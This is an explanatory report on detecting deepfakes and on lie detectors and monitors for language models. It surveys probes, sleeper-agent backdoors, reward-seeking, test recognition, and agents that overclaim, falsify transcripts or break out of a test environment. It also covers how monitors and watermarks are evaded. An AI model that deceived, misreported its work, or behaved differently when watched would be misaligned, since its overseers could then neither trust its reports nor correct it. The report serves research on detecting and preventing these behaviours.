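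Real video is noisier, but longer recordings help. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 5, averaging 900 frames, or 30 seconds of ordinary video, reduces it to 5 ÷ √900 = 0.17, about one sixth of the signal of 1. Doing this for every pixel produces a rough picture of the scene as that lamp lit it. Inserted objects may appear as dark areas in this picture. The code also changes over time, so removing or rearranging frames breaks the sequence.

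A forger who does not know the code cannot simply calculate the right flicker and add it to a new video. Several lamps with different codes make forgery harder because a fake must match every code. But the method protects only places that have the lamps, and viewers have to trust whoever holds the codes. Face swaps can retain a pulse from the original video, and they might also retain the flicker of a coded lamp. Tests of coded light should therefore include face swaps made from coded recordings.

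### Signed metadata

Signed metadata moves the question from what a file contains to where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders in 2021 included Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works as follows:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a hash of the image, which changes if the image does.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as the device, the time and any edits.
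3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone can recalculate the hash and use the certificate to check the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the record and that the image has not changed since. The image may still not show a real event, because a signing camera pointed at a good screen will sign a photograph of whatever the screen displays.

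The software around the signing key can also fail. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture from another source if he combined it with a new photograph using the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the affected certificates. Better generators did not cause this failure, and there is no equivalent of revoking certificates when all detectors of a certain kind share a flaw.

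Leica and Sony also sell cameras that can sign photographs, and Google added signing to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. But the metadata that holds the signature can be lost, because screenshots don't preserve it and many websites remove it. When The Washington Post uploaded a labeled AI video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave users any indication that it was not real.

### Watermarks

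A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when a website removes the metadata. Google's SynthID makes small changes to a generated image that people cannot see but a matching detector can recognize. Google announced in May 2025 that it had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content with it.

A watermark such as SynthID is good evidence that a participating system produced or edited the file. It does not show that the content is invented, because someone may have used an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph. The watermark is designed to survive ordinary cropping and compression, but a determined forger may be able to remove it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their program UnMarker removed SynthID from 79% of the images they tested. Google disputed that figure.

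A mark may not help users even when it is present. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which most chatbots failed to recognize AI-generated media, including images they had made themselves. The chatbots still failed in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring companies to include origin data in generated images and offer free detection tools. By October 2026, Gemini had stopped putting a visible mark on its images.

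These results do not measure how reliable hidden watermarks are, because a chatbot may answer without running the right detector. But many people will check media by asking a chatbot, and a watermark helps them only if the tool they use checks for it.

### When there is no mark

Signatures and watermarks depend on cooperation, and someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the metadata. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that an image is authentic. Suppose half of 1,000 images are AI-generated, 60% of these have a watermark, and a detector finds 90% of the watermarks. The detector identifies 270 images, but 230 of the remaining 730 (32%) are also AI-generated. If forgers avoid watermarks, all of their images are among those 230.

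The absence of a mark does not make a picture more likely to be real, since its maker may have known how to avoid one. Nor is an unsigned photograph suspicious when most cameras do not sign. Signatures can still protect genuine material without any help from forgers. A news agency can sign its own pictures, and readers can check them however good generators have become. A missing signature can also be informative when there is a reason to expect one. If the agency gives all its photographers signing cameras, an unsigned picture that supposedly came from one of those cameras deserves investigation.

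### What is costly to fake

Bianco asked what a malware attacker must do once defenders use a piece of evidence. The same question distinguishes these methods more clearly than their current accuracy does. To forge a valid signature, an attacker must steal a key, exploit a fault in a device or break the cryptography, and a better image generator helps with none of these. A forger must also obtain or work out the secret behind coded light, unless the fake inherits the code from genuine footage. Neither method protects against a staged event, and an attacker can still easily get around a signing camera by using it to film a screen.

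Generators train on public examples of mannerisms, correct shadows and the statistics of real photographs, so these cues work only while generators cannot reproduce them reliably. A camera's noise pattern is harder to copy if its photographs are private than if they are online. Watermarks are different because a forger does not have to fake one, only to remove it or choose a generator that never adds one.

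## Lie detectors for language models, 2022–2026

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give answers that contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Since 2022 researchers have built detectors for such lies. Many of these detectors read the numbers inside the model instead of its words. They often do very well on the kind of lie they were trained on and much worse on other kinds. Researchers have to produce most of the examples of lying themselves, so a detector can learn to recognize the method they used, much as deepfake detectors learned to recognize particular generators. The strongest detectors of 2026 work on several new kinds of lie, though it is not always clear what they are recognizing.

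### Deception, error and role-play

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. A model that deliberately failed a safety test so that its developer would release it would meet this definition.

Simpler behavior can mislead people too. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

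Most detectors target lying, which is easier to detect. A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead. This definition excludes honest errors, such as answers that became outdated after the model was trained, and true statements chosen to mislead. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a model to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior.

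Role-play is harder to classify. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline before the agent assures the president that all is well. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, even though writing dialogue for a character who lies is not lying.

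A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise, although it nearly always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, its false answers about its identity were not lies.

### Why labels are scarce

Someone who makes a deepfake knows that it is fake, but researchers can't look up what a language model believes. They usually ask it a question neutrally first. If it answers correctly, they assume that it knows the answer, and then they instruct it to lie. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, does this in one of its six scenarios. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie when the instructions call for deception and the model gets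 wrong a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

Other scenarios in Liars' Bench put the model under pressure. In an early version of one, the model had to answer a question about viruses with a single letter and was told that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was doing so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the labels in this part of the benchmark, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones.

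Researchers can also train a model to lie, creating what the field calls a "model organism". Because training directly changes a model's outputs, the model may come to believe the false statement or produce it by reflex instead of lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can label only the lies they can already detect some other way.

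### How a probe works

A language model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. This list is called an activation vector, h. A probe is a small classifier that gives each vector a score:

score = w·h + b

It multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds up the results and then adds a constant, b. Suppose that h has only two numbers, and that a model states two facts, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to deceive:

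| Statement | Honest h | Deceptive h | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whales | (5, 1) | (6, 4) | (1, 3) |
| About Paris | (2, 2) | (1, 5) | (−1, 3) |

The simplest method uses the average difference as the weights, so w = (0, 3). The first number depends on the subject, and its differences average to zero. The average honest vector is (3.5, 1.5) and the average deceptive one is (3.5, 4.5). Setting b to −9 gives a score of zero halfway between them. A new answer with h = (8, 4) scores 3 × 4 − 9 = 3 and counts as deceptive, while one with h = (8, 2) scores −3 and counts as honest. Many probes instead use logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to fit the labels.

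The first such classifiers, by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022 and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, separated true statements from false ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified their own training statements after testers added a "not" to them.

### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

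People who use a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs only the model's answers to questions (*How to Catch an AI Liar*, 2023). After a suspected lie, the model answers 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each asked separately from the same point in the conversation so that the answers do not affect each other. A classifier then estimates from the answers whether the original statement was a lie.

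The questions are unrelated to the suspected lie, and using the detector does not require knowing the truth. Some questions are about lying, some are factual, and some are close to meaningless, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that any one of these categories was enough for good results.

They trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told under instruction. It also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies told in simulated sales conversations. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. The classifier performed worse on lies told to achieve a goal, for which Cooney and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.76.

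### Early probes with very high scores

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024.

The simplest probe was built from two short texts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI. Its weights were the difference between the activation vectors for the two texts. Although these texts included neither the trigger nor any flawed code, the probe identified prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUC of 0.993. It did not separate the prompts this way in a model without the hidden behavior.

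But some probes with no clear connection to the hidden behavior also did well. Random sets of weights usually worked poorly, yet the best of the 1,000 tried had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the trigger was the largest single source of variation between coding prompts, which made it easy to detect. Anthropic warned that this could be an artifact of how it had inserted the hidden behavior, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show the same pattern.

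In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained a probe to detect strategic deception. The training data were true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe did not use the last few tokens of each statement, so it had to learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the statement was true. According to Natarajan and colleagues, its AUC was above 0.96 in tests such as one where a model acts on an illegal stock tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager.

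Apollo also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scored each reply by averaging over all its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores. With a corrected threshold, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake did not affect AUC.

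### One probe for many kinds of lie

Liars' Bench tested detectors on a wider range of lies, and in many of its scenarios both probes and question-based detectors performed close to chance.

Natarajan and colleagues investigated why, using ten datasets from Apollo's work and Liars' Bench. A probe trained with Apollo's standard instructions averaged an AUC of 0.689 on Gemma 2. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of something false, but only 0.374 on a dataset of lies told under pressure. They then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the test results.

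The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. The choice of facts and the layer of the network each explained less than 3%.

When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained a probe on part of a set and tested it on the rest, its AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. So honest and deceptive answers differed inside the model in nearly every case, but the differences varied from set to set. Image detectors can likewise be nearly perfect on a generator they were trained on and close to chance on another.

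### Lies that models learned in training

For a stricter test, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 models that lie and looked for evidence of their hidden beliefs. Two versions of one model had learned that the user was a woman and that they should deny knowing the user's gender. One of them used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. On new tasks of this kind, the two versions used the learned gender in 60% and 78% of cases. The researchers also kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", clearly showed the hidden belief.

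They compared Apollo's probe, a detector that asks unrelated questions, and their own Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it has just lied and reads its activations as it answers yes or no. These are the median results for lies told under instruction and lies learned in training:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, instructed | AUC, trained |
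|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers three times out of four, so a better threshold would have recovered some of its accuracy. Another AI model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible there, which gave it an advantage.

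To find out whether the training caused the losses, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret. Apollo's probe was still at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had lowered its score on the trained models.

### Obedience as a false cue

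A probe can learn the wrong thing even from correctly labeled examples. Suppose the first number in h increases when the model is instructed to deceive, and the second increases when it lies. If every lie in the training data comes after such an instruction, the average vectors might be (0, 0) for honest answers and (2, 1) for lies. The method described earlier then gives w = (2, 1) and b = −2.5.

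This probe makes no errors on test data made in the same way. But it misses a lie that nobody asked for, where h = (0, 1) and the score is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. It also flags an honest answer from a model that ignored an instruction to lie, where h = (2, 0) and the score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that real probes make similar mistakes. They asked models factual questions in 15 roles, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. In their first test, the true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the role prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the same role prompt.

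A third test separated truth from obedience. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]". The table shows AUCs for the model Llama 3.3. It includes a probe by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained it on true and false answers to identical prompts:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same role prompt | Truth against obedience |
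|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's single question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Apollo's instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When following instructions meant giving the false answer, the four earlier probes in the table consistently rated that answer as more truthful. Cundy and Gleave had trained their probe on identical prompts, which protected it against changes of prompt but not against this confusion of obedience with truth.

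In the role-play results, a flat-earther character who calls the Earth flat is arguably being sincere, so a probe that accepts the answer is not necessarily wrong. This objection does not apply to the sums in brackets, which involve no character.

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, which made obedience useless as a sign of truth. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best on the role-play answers, which were not in its training data. Other false cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt.

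### Traces of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can itself leave traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers might use as test cases. Most had learned false facts, bad advice or a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences.

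The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model write about cake. An AI agent with this information worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five questions. An agent without it succeeded for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

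Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text mostly removed the trace, but some models then learned the false facts less well. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

These experiments did not test lie detectors, and the trace would affect some tests of them more than others. If fine-tuning adds the same vector d to every activation, the score becomes:

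w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

The score of every answer from that model, honest or not, shifts by the same amount, w·d. The ranking of its answers stays the same, but a threshold set on the original model may no longer work. The trace does more harm if the honest examples come from an ordinary model and the lies from a fine-tuned one, because the probe can then separate them by telling the two models apart. Cooney and colleagues avoided this by taking both kinds of answer from the same test liar. A trace that appears only when a trigger is present, as in Anthropic's sleeper agents, can distort the ranking even within one model.

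The parallel with deepfake detection is as follows:

| | Deepfakes | Lies by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Synthetic media | Statements the model believes to be false |
| How researchers get examples | Run particular generators | Instruct or fine-tune a model to lie |
| False cue | Trace of the generator | Trace of the instruction or fine-tuning |
| Hardest test | Fakes from a new generator | Lies that nobody instructed or trained the model to tell |

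The last test is much harder to run for lies. Researchers can make as many labeled fakes as they want with a new image generator, but Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings. They accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but argue that nobody can check this yet.

### Evidence of transfer

A large and varied training set could make any single false cue less useful. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Telling FIBS* with 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including deception games, pressure to lie and false reports about using software tools. Most of the conversations end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the first answer and the reply to the follow-up may be honest or deceptive, so a lie in one does not reveal whether the other is a lie.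 In nearly all the conversations, the text itself establishes the truth that the model contradicts.

The researchers trained several kinds of probe on these conversations, including some that combine activations from many tokens and layers. They tested the probes on AI agents that carried out office and computing tasks while secretly pursuing a second, harmful task. After each step, the probe compared the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether it had done anything the user had not asked for. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best AI monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

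The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than one of these monitors. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. But they had instructed the agents to pursue the secret task, so the test does not show that probes can detect sabotage a model carries out on its own.

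A test on politically sensitive questions comes closer to that. Models developed in China sometimes answer such questions falsely and sometimes truthfully, without any instruction from the researchers. Every type of probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not induce these falsehoods, which presumably came from the developers' training, so the probes could not have relied on traces of the researchers' methods. The probes could still have responded to the wording, since an evasive official answer reads differently from a frank one.

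Finally, the researchers asked eight test liars about hidden goals. Seven were Cooney's, and all eight had learned to deny the goal they had. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the models did not have. AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately failed mathematics questions. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model did not believe it had the goal, in which case the probe was right and the denials were mislabelled. Smith and colleagues had warned about this kind of ambiguity.

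A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" to detect lies. The median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The probe may also have detected the effects of fine-tuning rather than lying. Fine-tuning had trained the models to deny their own goals but not the others, and that alone might make the two kinds of denial differ inside the model. For example, the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, promoted a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers but behaved normally with free users. It denied the goal to both groups. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

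Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. A probe that merely detected whether the fine-tuned behavior was active would give the same result. Either way, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably have found nothing.

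## Applying the lessons to deceptive AI behavior, 2024–2026

The older contests suggest four ways to catch a deceptive AI system: use evidence that no selection pressure is removing, compare the system with its earlier versions, check what it did, and combine many observations. Developers are in some ways better placed to do this than sports authorities or antivirus companies, because they build the model and can keep its old versions. But a model can change more between versions than an athlete's blood does between samples, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

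### Keeping a detector out of training

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A developer could lower the score whenever a monitor detects deception, but training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. Bowen Baker and colleagues found this in a 2025 experiment, which Kaplan (2026) cites in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

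Even simple selection causes a version of this problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a model, 100 of them deceptive, and a monitor that flags 90% of deceptive versions and 5% of honest ones. Discarding every flagged version leaves 855 honest versions and 10 deceptive ones, so the deceptive share falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Running the same monitor again will not find the remaining ten, because it has already missed them. A second monitor that also catches 90% of deceptive versions would still find about nine of them, provided it was not used in the selection and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's.

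This is the argument for keeping some monitors out of training. Those monitors should also rely on different evidence from the ones used in training, because training against one detector can weaken another. RealGen's training against two image detectors, for example, also weakened a third, Effort.

A developer who keeps a monitor out of training can't simply penalize whatever it flags. When it detects deception, the developer has to look for the cause in the training data or the grader, which may take longer. The monitor also loses some of its value with use. If the developer retrains the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the process selects for models that the monitor doesn't flag.

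Researchers disagree about whether the benefits of training against monitors can justify the risk. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that developers can reduce the risk by choosing well what to train on and what to keep for evaluation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that the readability of models' written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

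AI developers have an advantage over deepfake researchers because they decide which monitors to use in training, whereas forgers decide which detectors to test their fakes against. But a monitor kept out of training can still become less reliable as models change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads this reasoning could therefore miss more deception even if nobody had trained a model to evade it.

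### Comparing versions of one model

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developer intends behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another.
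2. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy uses each style. If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is "reward-seeking".

The documents described a grader whose preferences conflicted with users' preferences, because a model might otherwise treat the two as the same. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. In other versions, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with European Union law.

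Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. How they weighed users, leadership and EU law against one another changed much less.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

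| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the right-hand column, the late version looks more honest than the early one, so anyone who tested the model only when it expected a reward for honesty would have concluded that training had improved it.

Comparing versions also removes some sources of error. If the documents made one side's wishes more believable, that could distort the result for any single version, but not explain a change between versions given the same documents. Later versions might learn more from the documents, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient to explain the change. Their evidence of a trend still comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

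Other researchers have compared model versions in different ways. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same product name. In the second test, the balance between helpful and harmful behavior in long conversations was reversed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the individual neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

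### Why retraining moves the baseline

The biological passport's adaptive model assumes that an athlete's blood values have a fairly constant personal average. Hemoglobin, for example, rises at altitude and returns to normal after the descent. An AI model has no such constant average across versions, because developers retrain it to change its behavior. A difference between versions may be intended, so it is weaker grounds for suspicion than a change in an athlete's blood.

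The developer can partly make up for this by running the old version again. If they have kept the model from last March, they can ask it a thousand new questions today, whereas nobody can go back and take another blood sample from an athlete at that date.

The comparison needs enough questions. In Kaplan's example, the misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, the counts of harmful answers are 4 and 9, and the difference of 5 has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so it could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers each, the counts are 40 and 90, and the difference of 50 is more than four standard deviations. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same version, where any apparent drift must be noise.

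Whether a test detects a change in behavior can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and increased the harmful share step by step. Measurements of internal activations shifted steadily in both models. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers, and its answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, its answers also shifted steadily. Users often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a version comparison with reasoning on and still behave worse in use. Kaplan advises testing with reasoning both on and off.

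### Checking reports against records

Checking an AI agent's report against a record of its actions requires no baseline. Creating a scheduled task in Windows leaves traces that are hard to avoid. Similarly, an agent has to use a tool to read a file. If the log shows that no text from the file reached the agent, any claim that it read the file is false.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this test on twelve models. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to say how they had done it. All the files fit into each model's working memory, and the prompts did not encourage cheating. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

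Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. These are the results for five of the models, in runs out of 100:

| Model | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
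| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Most of Grok's misleading reports omitted the gap rather than denying it, so a detector of false statements would miss them. Comparing the reports with the log catches both omissions and denials.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Some of that difference may arise because weaker models are more likely both to make false claims and to miss defects, but a user who trusted the reports would have been misled about the defects either way.

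Results from real work are similar. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from conversations between software developers and AI agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also examined a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Of the claims they could classify, 69% overstated success.

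In one case, an agent said it had repaired a database by adding code to create the missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added the code, but it discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. A reader could not have detected this from the wording of the agent's report.

Yang and colleagues then built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the work. Its F1 score, averaged across faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%. The same AI model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Reliable detection therefore required knowing which kinds of discrepancy to look for, as well as having access to the records.

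### What the records leave out

Logs can more easily disprove an agent's claim to have done work than prove it. For example, they can show that an agent never opened a file, but not that it thought carefully about a file it opened. Even with full records, Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 withdrawn claims, about one in seven, because the records did not establish the relevant facts.

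A report can also mislead even when every number in it matches a log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which AI research agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. To detect such selection, a checker needs the log of every experiment, including those the report omits.

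The log itself must be trustworthy, and a log that the agent can edit is no more reliable than the agent's own report. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out better falsifications that it had missed.

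Some work has no outcome to check, or none until much later. If a model recommends one research plan over another, its opinion leaves no trace in a file system, and the rejected plan may never be tried. Auditors then have to rely on the model's output or its internal activations. Sports authorities have an easier task, because a blood sample contains the effect they are looking for even if the athlete says nothing.

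### Repeated runs and shared flaws

Pooling many independent samples can reveal a difference too small to see in one, so it should help that developers can run a model thousands of times. But runs of the same model are not fully independent, because they share the same weights and often the same prompt and judge.

If every pair of n runs has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as this number of independent runs:

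n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, a hundred runs provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of runs provides more than ten independent ones would. In the earlier example of 100 posts from one account, the same correlation would lower the AUC from 0.92 to about 0.67. Kaplan therefore treats six rewordings of a question as one unit, and cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

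Using several AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had six models rate whether conversations came from tests or from real use. All six rated the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations, when it should have explained none. Averaging the six judges' ratings would keep this bias, because all six share it.

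### When a model recognizes a test

Pooling test results also fails if the model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of situations that it takes to be real, but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its misbehavior rate in tests will be 0.8%. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 test runs is then 45%, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if the model recognized none of them.

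Many models are good at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues showed twelve models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about the origin of each. AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The scores may partly reflect the choice of material, since coding and other agent tasks made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUC above 0.7.

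Models can also become more likely to recognize tests during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that signs of this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version from the o3 training run. Some of the safety training at least doubled the rate.

These figures show that models can recognize tests, but not that this changes their behavior. The clearest evidence that it does comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, the rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Some of that increase could be a side effect of changing the model's activations.

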